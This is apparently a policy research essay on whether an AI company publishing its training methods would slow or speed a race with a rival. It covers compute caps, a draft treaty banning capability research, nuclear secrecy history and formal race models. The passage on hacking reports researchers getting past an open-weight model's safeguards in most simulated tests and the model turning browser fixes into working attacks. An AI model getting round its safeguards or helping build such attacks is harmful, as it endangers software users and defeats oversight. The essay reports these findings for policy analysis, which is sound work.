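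These successes might give too optimistic a picture, because failed attempts attract less attention. Companies that know how a competitor's system works have still had to run their own experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, according to Epoch AI. They have to guess some of their competitors' methods, so a full release would presumably save some of that compute. But they would still need experiments to adapt the methods to their own data and chips, and engineers who could tell why a large training run was going wrong.

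The rival's starting point matters too, because a published recipe, like a stolen one, is useful only to someone who can carry it out. A company that already trains large models has staff who have solved many of the same problems. A 1.5-fold edge over such a rival, shrinking over a year or two, seems a reasonable guess, but that figure is probably far too low for a government starting from nothing.

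In this example, the result depends heavily on this guess. A 1.5-fold edge adds only about two months to the gap that remains after publication. If the leader's unwritten skills were worth a factor of three, the rival would still be about 15 months behind after the leader published every document it had, only two months closer than before.

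## What would publication spread to everyone else?

A leader that publishes its methods to reassure one rival cannot choose who else reads them. Other governments, small companies and criminals can download the same files on the same day. The rival trusts the release because it is permanent, but that also means the leader can't withdraw a method if it discovers a year later that the method makes a dangerous capability much cheaper to develop.

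Some readers will also use a publication in ways its authors did not want. Firefox's developers work in public, so the code for a security fix can appear online before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each.

### Who could use the methods

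Most people could do little with a published method for training large models, because they have too few chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest paying particular attention to cheaper methods that improve a model after its main training run. One is fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a small set of examples. Another is scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. A small team, or even one person, could use these methods to improve a model that anyone can download and whose expensive training a company has already paid for. The Light-R1 project did something similar for mathematics.

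Whether this spread does harm depends on the method. The RAND team contrasts techniques that improve medical reasoning with techniques that make it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction. For methods that improve AI in general, they call the choice between spreading and controlling them "highly contested" and take no side. They say the answer might change as AI gains new capabilities.

A leader might therefore want to publish everything except its most dangerous methods, but the rival would have to trust the leader about which methods those were. A leader that wanted to keep its best method secret could call it dangerous. That claim might be true, since a method that makes AI much more capable in general probably also makes it more capable of harm.

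### How long a dangerous capability stays restricted

Hacking offers some of the best evidence on how quickly a restricted capability reaches everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on software without human help, and gave access only to selected defenders. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). About five months after the announcement, anyone could download Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, which is also strong at building complete attacks. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, so it has an interest in this comparison.

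Two other organisations have measured the delay. Epoch AI combines hacking tests into a single index, and GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on that index in October 2026. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks, one of which required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before it. AISI had measured a delay of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests and models,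 so their figures don't show whether the delay grew again between July and October.

AISI describes the delay as time for defenders to prepare, and the 10,000 vulnerabilities are a sign of how much they can do in that time. Publishing the leader's methods would probably shorten the delay. People without chips would benefit once a company with enough chips used the methods to train a better model and released its weights. If publication closed 41% of the gap, as in the earlier example of a leader and its rival, a delay of six and a half months would fall to just under four. This estimate is rough, partly because open-weight developers may already be catching up through distillation.

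People disagree about how much harm a shorter delay would do. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier claim that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open from the start. He had expected more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change in the level of risk. A few weeks after he made the claim, so many critical vulnerabilities came to light that people began to speak of "Black October". Lambert largely stands by his view, though he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

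He also points out that finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. The Firefox attack, for example, could copy files from a user's computer only after the attacker got the user to visit a particular website. The October disclosures don't settle the argument, because defenders report vulnerabilities to fix them. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. Neither side has shown how many attacks open models have made possible.

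### How published methods weaken compute caps

One way to slow AI development is to cap the compute that anyone may use to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, proposes a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP (the arithmetic operations that chips carry out during training).

Suppose a dangerous capability requires a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The cap prohibits a run that large. If someone then publishes a method that cuts the necessary compute threefold, the same capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP and fits under the cap, without anyone breaking the rules or buying more chips.

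This happens gradually even without a single large release. If a capability takes *C* FLOP today, the cap is *K*, and methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, the capability fits under the cap after

years = ln(C / K) / ln(g)

The table uses RAND's threefold estimate of yearly progress and Epoch AI's tenfold one.

| Compute needed today | Time until it fits under 10²⁴ FLOP at threefold a year | At tenfold a year |
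|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 12 months | 6 months |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 25 months | 12 months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 50 months | 24 months |

Secret methods weaken a cap only for the company that has them, while publishing them weakens it for everyone, including developers in countries that never signed the agreement. If a leader's methods were five times as efficient as everyone else's, publishing them would shorten the cap's useful life by about 18 months, assuming efficiency otherwise improves threefold a year.

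Regulators could respond by lowering the cap, and publication would help them choose the new number. If the best methods were secret, they wouldn't know what a developer could build with 10²⁴ FLOP. But a lower cap is harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues would allow clusters of up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. They calculate that such a cluster would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. With methods five times as efficient, it could train an equally capable model in under five months. To restore the two-year delay, regulators would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters to about three chips. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, but think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

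Publication might affect small clusters less than this arithmetic implies. The most important methods that Gundlach and colleagues studied help less in small training runs, and the same may be true of the published methods.

Some methods can also weaken a cap without making training more efficient. A technique for training one model across many small, scattered clusters would let a developer avoid the monitored facilities. Better prompting or scaffolding uses no training compute, so a cap on training would not restrict it. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many with open weights, and accept that nobody can stop people from using those.

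### The proposal to ban the research

Scher and colleagues conclude that a cap is not enough and that governments must also stop the research that would undermine it. They want to prevent the creation of artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and each would have a veto over the technical body that ran the agreement.

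The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- methods for training AI outside monitored facilities or evading the caps
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Countries could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. Scher and colleagues want the list of banned activities to be this broad so that countries remain responsible even if researchers divide a project among several countries. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it did not advance AI's general abilities.

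The draft also controls which methods developers may use. Any training run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. They would check the training code against a list of permitted techniques, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

It is harder to check that nobody is doing such research on a small scale. Each government would have an agency that kept in contact with researchers in neighbouring fields, punished violations and gave people a secure way to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview former AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would receive legal protection and, if necessary, asylum.

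Countries could also request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the council in charge would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Its initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory.

Scher and colleagues think this system is feasible because few people can do frontier research. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that a few hundred of them are critical. They expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects. But they acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary computers could work on an entirely different approach to AI.

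They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for doing it anyway. The first is steady progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, regulators eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which they doubt is possible and think would be wrong anyway. The second is sudden progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, about two years of normal progress, and the next such jump might come with little warning. The third is that researchers might find an approach that needs far less compute than today's methods, and counting chips would then no longer work.

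All three reasons apply whether researchers publish their work or keep it secret. Scher and colleagues argue against continuing the research at all, and they don't consider whether publication could reassure a rival. A leader that published a powerful secret training method would probably violate their draft agreement.

The ban could also make existing secrets last longer. Today a leader's methods lose their value as others catch up, but if research stopped everywhere, a leader with methods five times as efficient might keep that advantage for decades. The list of permitted techniques partly solves this, because the leader could not use an unlisted method in any large training run that inspectors knew about. But the leader would still know the method and could start using it immediately after leaving the agreement. The draft therefore limits what spreads to everyone else, but reassures the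 rival less about what the leader already knows.

### Can anyone contain the information?

One objection to both secrecy and bans is that information leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain a company's methods. The experts they consulted thought attackers of any skill level could exploit human weaknesses, such as employees who say too much at conferences or social events. If a secret would soon become public anyway, publishing it now gives other people only a short head start.

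Most leaks spread a secret less widely than publication does. A government that steals a method has strong reasons to keep it secret, so the theft may help one capable rival without helping criminals or small teams. Banning research is also an easier way to stop a method from spreading than relying on a company to guard it, because a method that hasn't been discovered can't be leaked.

Another objection is that secrecy favours the largest companies. The RAND team's findings provide some support for this argument, though the team does not make it. Protecting methods against the most capable attackers would require isolated facilities, government-standard background checks, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Companies might need a government's help with these measures, and a small company probably could not afford them and might not get that help. But publication would not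 remove the advantage of size, because compute matters so much at the frontier.

Physicists faced the problem of containment in 1939. That February, Leo Szilard of Columbia University began asking colleagues to hold back their papers on nuclear fission, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission only weeks earlier, and Szilard feared Germany would use it to build a bomb. Under one proposal, authors would submit their papers as usual, to prove who made a discovery first, but ask the journals to delay publication. Most of the American and British scientists in the field were receptive, and the editors of the main journals agreed.

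The plan still failed that year. Communication with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, was difficult, and some American scientists saw no need for secrecy. The US government didn't impose secrecy either. In April 1940, an admiral at a meeting of its uranium committee told the scientists to censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

By then Szilard had withheld a paper of his own, and others did the same. In June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers on fission before publication. Sensitive papers went to a limited number of researchers, and the journals would print them later with their original dates.

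One withheld paper reported how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. It showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor so that the chain reaction can continue. German scientists made similar measurements but got the wrong answer. They ignored graphite for the rest of the war and used heavy water instead, but never had enough of it for their key experiments. Quist believes the German programme might have been significantly different if its scientists had seen the American result. Another withheld paper, by Louis Turner of Princeton, described how a reactor could make plutonium from the common form of uranium. This offered a route to a bomb that avoided enriching uranium and may have been easier in some respects.

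Germany lacked an accurate measurement of carbon, so its programme depended on a scarce material when carbon, a common one, would have worked. Just as that measurement would have eased Germany's shortage of materials, published AI methods could help a developer with few chips. But the secrecy succeeded partly by luck, because withholding the American paper would have achieved little if the Germans had measured carbon correctly. The scientists also took about 16 months to set up a working system of secrecy, even though their field was small and most of them were willing to cooperate.

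### What know-how is worth without materials

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment, a test of whether young physicists could design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. Their task was to design one that would give a small country significant influence abroad. The first two participants, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined a year later, and Pipkorn eventually left for another job at the laboratory.

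To keep secret knowledge out, the organisers had the physicists communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the project, the physicists could have finished much sooner with a uranium bomb like the one dropped on Hiroshima. They chose a plutonium implosion bomb because it was more efficient, had more potential for development and was a more interesting problem. After about three person-years of work, they had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to build. A Livermore weapons designer told them that the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

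The physicists had some advantages that a small country might lack. They could use Livermore's computers, and one of the laboratory's weapons designers ranked them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) adds that when they wanted to test something, they sent a written description to anonymous bomb designers, who calculated the result. So even if the physicists read only public sources, they also got answers from people with secret knowledge.

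They also used literature on explosives, shock waves and reactors that had been published for other purposes, much of it through a programme to spread civilian nuclear energy. Everything in their bibliography was unclassified, but the US government still keeps the list secret, presumably because it would show readers which papers matter. A complete release of AI methods would provide this guidance along with the methods themselves.

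But the design was only a small part of the work of building a bomb. Three physicists had done it part-time. The project estimated that a reactor and processing plants able to produce 50 kilograms of plutonium would cost about $60 million, and that running them would take another $10 million a year and several hundred people. Nautilus magazine counts only five more countries that have acquired nuclear weapons since the experiment began, and concludes that the main obstacle was getting plutonium or enriched uranium, not know-how.

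The comparison with nuclear weapons is encouraging for someone who wants to publish AI methods, since a country or criminal group without many chips could not train a frontier model from a published recipe. But the comparison is imperfect, because a published training method reduces the number of chips its users need, while a published bomb design does not make plutonium cheaper to produce. And for fine-tuning and scaffolding, the expensive material is a trained model, which anyone can already download.

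## Does sharing know-how slow a race or speed it up?

If publication brought a rival closer to the leader, the rival might feel safe enough to slow down, or it might see a chance to win and speed up. The leader might change its behaviour too, because a smaller lead would protect it less. Political scientists and economists have modelled such races, with different results on whether sharing makes them safer.

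### Know-how in exchange for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) makes the most favourable case for sharing. It analyses a deal in which the leader shares some of its know-how and the laggard agrees not to race. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs.

In the model, two states work towards transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Each has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in steps, and the leader starts some steps ahead. Each period goes as follows.

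1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. Research produces a new step with probability *ν*. If the step goes beyond what either state knew, there is a chance *θ* that it is the breakthrough.
3. Research may also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states. The expected harm to each is *λφ* for every period of research by either of them.
4. The state that is ahead decides how many steps to share.

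A step is worth *α* per period. The leader gets all of this value if only the leader has the step, and the states split the value if both have it. After the breakthrough, the winner gains *τ* per period and the loser loses *κ*.

Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader discovers a new step, it gives the laggard an older one, so its lead stays the same. If the laggard does research or the leader doesn't share, the bargain ends for good and both states race.

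In Stafford and Trager's example, a period of research has a 40% chance of producing a new step and causes each state an expected harm of 0.25. A step that breaks new ground has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough, and each step is worth 0.9 per period. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4. Payoffs lose 5% of their value for every period of delay. The laggard breaks the bargain if the leader is one step ahead, and the leader breaks it if the lead is three or more steps. Both keep it only when the lead is two steps, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

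With these numbers, the margin is narrow. Leaving aside what its existing knowledge earns, a laggard one step behind expects to gain 1.7 by racing and to lose 2.4 under the bargain. A laggard two steps behind expects to lose 4.7 by racing, so it prefers the bargain. The leader is most tempted to cheat just after a discovery. With a two-step lead, sharing is worth 43.9 to the leader and withholding 43.1. With a three-step lead, sharing is still worth 43.9, but withholding is worth 44.4 because a laggard that far behind is unlikely to catch up.

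Stafford and Trager do not add up the total harm from failures, but the same rules determine it:

| Situation | Who does research | Average periods until the breakthrough | Total periods of research | Expected harm to each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step lead, nothing shared | Both | 24 | 48 | 12.0 |
| Two-step lead, bargain in force | Leader only | 25 | 25 | 6.3 |
| No lead, everything published | Both | 22 | 44 | 11.0 |

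If the leader starts three steps ahead, both states would race. Giving away one step cuts the lead to two, which makes the bargain possible, slows the race and reduces the expected harm by almost half. The leader would be just willing to do this, because the choice is the same as after a discovery with a two-step lead.

If the leader instead publishes everything, the two states are level and the leader has nothing left to offer in return for restraint, so both race. If the leader could have kept a two-step lead and the bargain, full publication raises expected harm by about three quarters and brings the breakthrough three periods earlier.

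Publication can also restart a race that has already ended. If *α* were 0.3 in this example, a distant laggard would give up even without a deal. For the laggard, the downside of a period of research, including the harm from its own failures, would be 1.25, and the benefit would be only 1.14. Publishing the leader's methods would once again give the laggard a chance of winning.

### What keeps the bargain going

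The leader could pay the laggard to stay out of the race, but Stafford and Trager find that this sometimes fails where sharing works. While the payments continue, the leader pulls further ahead. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to threaten to race, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will not accept the deal. Sharing avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to retaliate.

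The bargain can also hold without perfect monitoring. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research secretly, but for some parameter values it still prefers not to, because research is expensive and a failure would reveal the secret work. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader has to share one step on a fixed schedule, whether or not it has found anything new.

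This second version is relevant to AI because a rival can't verify that a disclosure is complete but can notice when a scheduled release doesn't arrive. The arrangement may still collapse through bad luck. If the leader makes no discoveries for long enough, it runs out of steps to share, and the laggard can't tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to a treaty that let five powers keep theirs, and obtained a promise of help with civilian nuclear technology. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. Scholars disagree about how much the promise helped keep that number low. Some studies find that countries receiving civilian help are more likely to seek weapons, although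 one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely.

The treaty powers offered know-how about reactors and kept their bomb designs secret. AI methods would be harder to divide this way, since a better general training method helps both to build commercial products and to reach the breakthrough.

### Why a small lead can be dangerous

In Stafford and Trager's model, more research means more failures, but a state cannot choose to do its research more carefully. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the main choice is how careful to be. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

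A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead by *Δ*. To overtake it, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore raise its safety until these two payoffs are equal, which happens at

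s = Δ / e

With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. In the earlier example of a leader with ten times the compute and methods five times as efficient, publication closed 41% of the gap. If it reduced the lead *Δ* by the same proportion, the leader would choose less safety because the second team had become a more serious threat, and the chance of disaster would rise to about 71%.

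Sharing could also reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to build trust, along with joint projects and common aims. But enmity would have to fall by 41% just to keep the risk at 50%, and their model does not estimate how much trust sharing would create.

Sharing the prize reduces the incentive to race without narrowing the lead. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a promise by every firm to donate part of its profits if it wins. If firms pledge a share *p* of the prize, and regard the donated money as *w* times as bad as a disaster, the enmity that matters for their choices becomes

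e × (1 − p) / (1 − pw)

If they pledged half the prize and *w* were 0.2, enmity of 0.8 would fall to 0.44. The chance of disaster after publication would then be about 47%, slightly lower than before the leader published. A leader that shares its methods might therefore need to share the gains from AI as well.

### Knowing how capable a rival is

A rival can learn from a publication how to build better AI, and also something about how capable the leader is. These two kinds of information can have different effects, and either can be revealed without the other. For example, outside evaluators could report on a company's progress without revealing its methods, and a thief could learn a method without learning how well the company's latest model performs.

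Armstrong and colleagues' best-known result concerns knowledge of capability. They compare races in which teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. The most extra capability a team can have, *μ*, determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
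|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows, since a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tailor its risks to the competition. But in the second row, the race is safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

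In the original model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) adds luck to the model, so a team that is behind may still win. Revealing capabilities leads rivals to cut corners if they discover they are close, and to compete less if they discover they are far apart. The paper shows that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if small leads are highly decisive. When luck matters more, public knowledge is often safer.

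Not knowing a rival's capabilities can also be dangerous. Emery and colleagues suggest that the United States put speed ahead of safety in its wartime bomb project partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two states could each overestimate their own strength and go to war expecting to win. Better information might prevent that mistake, but it could also alarm a state that learned it was falling behind.

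All these comparisons hold capabilities fixed and change only what the teams know about them. Publishing methods also makes the teams' capabilities more alike. In terms of Emery and colleagues' two effects, this makes rivals more likely to discover that they are close, which is the dangerous case.

### Restraint that depends on what each side sees

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to the others afterwards. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster is a risk whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

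Profits grow at rate *a* with a firm's own capability and fall at rate *b* with its rival's. Let *h* be the effective rate of disaster while both firms race. Pacing can be an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it, if

h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b)

and racing can be one if

h ≤ (1 − g)a

With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, firms always race if *h* is below 0.5. If *h* is between 0.5 and 1, they may race or not, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 1, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium.

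At *h* = 0.9, with the discount rate Fudenberg and Koh use in their examples, two firms that start level would each earn about 16% more by pacing than by racing. But if one firm will race whatever happens, the other does better to race too.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms can see each other's progress only when a new model is deployed. Until then, a firm could race in secret and build a lead. If the disaster rate is a constant 0.9 whenever the firms are ahead of safety, their formula implies that pacing survives only if the delay before anyone notices is short enough that a cheating firm's lead would raise its profits by less than about 84%. If the danger is low enough, no amount of transparency sustains pacing, and if it is high enough, pacing can survive any delay.

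This supports continuous disclosure of progress more than a single release of methods. Publishing new methods promptly might show a rival what the leader was doing, but only if the leader held nothing back. Fudenberg and Koh suggest a more direct solution, in which outside evaluators such as the nonprofit METR follow a company's internal work. That would shorten the delay without revealing the methods.

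Compared with Armstrong and colleagues' model, theirs also makes being level look less dangerous. In the version of pacing they analyse, a leader that is not too far ahead of safety research slows down while its rival catches up, and then both advance at the pace of safety. Publication could help the rival catch up faster. The firms might then race instead of pacing themselves, because racing remains an equilibrium at *h* = 0.9.

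### Which secrets a leader would choose to publish

The effect of openness on a race can depend on what is shared. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, thinks that openness about safety techniques and an organisation's goals is probably good. Openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make competition tighter around the time advanced AI arrives. The winner might then be unable to use any safety method that caused a delay or limited performance without falling behind. But openness may also make it less likely that a small group keeps all the benefits.

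In Armstrong and colleagues' model, publishing a safety technique could let a team reach a given level of safety while losing less ground to its rivals. A leader that published all its know-how would release such techniques along with methods that help rivals catch up. Publishing only the safety techniques would probably make the race safer, but it would do little to convince a rival that the leader had given up its advantage.

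Openness also affects how fast the whole field moves. Bostrom thinks progress will plausibly speed up if one lab publishes more than is commercially sensible, because others can build on its work and have much the same incentives as before. A rule that made every lab publish could slow research down, since a firm would gain less from a discovery it couldn't keep to itself, but it could also speed research up by reducing duplicated effort. Bostrom finds the overall effect ambiguous.

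Inventors would still get some rewards under such a rule. Copying takes time, so an inventor would still have a short lead. Inventors can also profit from owning something that the invention makes more valuable. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company whose new technique lets it exploit its own ore deposits, even if competitors copy the technique. A company with many chips would similarly still have a reason to look for better training methods.

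*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) examines whether leaders would publish voluntarily. Each team in the model tries to maximise its position relative to its best competitor. A team that opens its work benefits from outside contributions, reputation and easier recruitment, but its competitors benefit too. It therefore opens its work only if its own gain is larger than the improvement in its best competitor's position.

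Suppose that a leader would gain two units of progress from openness and its closest competitor would gain five. The leader stays closed, because openness would shrink its lead by three units. If a team far behind would also gain two units, and the leader would learn almost nothing from its work, that team would publish. Under this model, the teams most willing to publish therefore seem to be those whose secrets matter least to the leader.

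Mladenovic and colleagues' model includes no accidents or disasters, so it can't show whether openness is dangerous. But it explains why a leader would want something in return for sharing its most valuable methods, such as the restraint in Stafford and Trager's bargain.

### How people behaved in an experimental race

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 online participants who played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

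The player who was ahead at the end won a large prize but could suffer a setback that wiped out their earnings. The chance of a setback rose with the proportion of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and that players' attitudes to risk would help to predict their choices. But players were about as likely to choose unsafe development at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

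The finding in the title came from exploratory analysis afterwards. The clearest pattern was that players responded to their opponents. When two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made an unsafe choice rather than a safe one.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result was barely significant, and not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimates instead link each step ahead to slightly higher odds of another unsafe choice.

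Even if falling behind makes people less careful, closing the gap may not make a race safer. A smaller gap should make the laggard more careful but the leader less careful, and in these estimates the two effects are about the same size. The setbacks also hurt only the player who suffered them, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

### Which assumptions decide the answer

The models disagree mostly because they assume different things about the lead, about restraint and about the source of danger.

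Sharing know-how can move the leader's lead into or out of the range where a bargain works. In Stafford and Trager's example, giving away one step made a bargain possible, but giving away all three made it impossible. Real states can't count their lead in steps, so a leader couldn't easily tell how much to share. Because the leader would keep its chips, it might still have a moderate lead after full publication if its rival had much less compute. If the rival had nearly as much, the leader would have almost no lead, and both sides would have good reason to race.

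Whether restraint is conditional probably matters more. In Stafford and Trager's model, sharing slows the race because each side can punish the other for cheating. A leader that has published its methods can't take them back if the rival starts racing, so it can only threaten to stop publishing new ones. That threat has some force if methods improve quickly, and a leader could strengthen it by releasing its existing methods in stages. A leader that published everything at once and asked for nothing in return would have to hope that its rival slowed down because it felt less threatened.

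How dangerous a close race is depends on what causes disasters. If disasters happen because the winner cuts corners, as Armstrong and colleagues assume, narrowing the lead is dangerous unless sharing also makes losing much less painful. If they happen because too many parties are doing risky research, the size of the lead matters mainly because it affects who keeps racing. If both sides would rather slow down but can't see what the other is doing, the solution is to make progress visible, and publishing methods is only one way to do that.

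Unconditionally publishing AI know-how seems more likely to speed up a race than to slow it. Publication helps the rival immediately, while the rival's restraint would depend on trust, which publication might not create. A deal in which both sides hold back and can see each other's progress has a better chance of slowing the race, and scheduled releases of know-how could give the rival a reason to stay in the deal.

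## Must the disclosure be public, or would a rival or an inspectorate do?

A leader that wants to reassure one rival may not have to tell the whole world its methods. It could disclose them only to the rival or to inspectors, or keep them secret and let the rival check what it does with its chips. Each of these would spread dangerous methods less widely than publication, so publication needs some advantage that makes up for the wider spread.

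### What total research transparency would make public

The AI Futures Project makes the fullest case for openness in *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this proposal, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. The two countries would regulate advanced AI jointly, let each other see the research, and discuss banning anything that worried either of them. In a supplement, the group also recommends "total research transparency", which means showing almost all of the research to everyone else too.

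Under the plan, companies would train and study new models in special research data centres, with American and Chinese auditors monitoring the work. Two databases would record it. The first would hold model weights, some training data and some training settings, and nobody could look directly into it, not even the company's own researchers. The second would hold everything else, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. Anyone could request material from the second database, and a public archive would keep a copy of whatever left the data centre. Members of the public could also buy computing time at the centres and run experiments on partly trained models, with the same access as company researchers.

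All outgoing information would have to fit through a channel of about one megabyte per second, and an auction would decide who could use it. This limit would help keep model weights from getting out but would hardly slow the spread of methods. A one-terabyte model would need the whole channel for nearly 12 days, whereas 50,000 lines of code would need about two seconds. The AI Futures Project expects almost all new algorithms to become public immediately.

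The closed database could still hide useful information. DeepSeek's clip ratio, for example, was a single training setting, and people who tried to copy R1 without such details struggled. But the leader's researchers could not read the database either, so they would find it hard to take those settings elsewhere.

The group also considered keeping research behind a security boundary. Under filtered transparency, auditors from both countries would work inside the boundary, and the public would see only reports that both sides had approved, possibly redacted. Researchers could still come and go, and the group thinks most leaked methods would get out through them. Algorithmic security would be stricter, keeping researchers and auditors on site and preventing them from communicating with the outside. The last alternative was a ban on large-scale AI research, which would leave no new methods to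 disclose.

The AI Futures Project very roughly estimated how much algorithmic progress would leak under each regime. The last column applies these estimates to the earlier example, in which the leader has ten times the compute and methods five times as efficient, and the rival starts about 17 months behind. It assumes that the rival gets the same share of the leader's advantage in methods, measured in logarithms.

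| Regime | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks | How far behind the rival would be |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 13 months |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 14 months |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 16 months |

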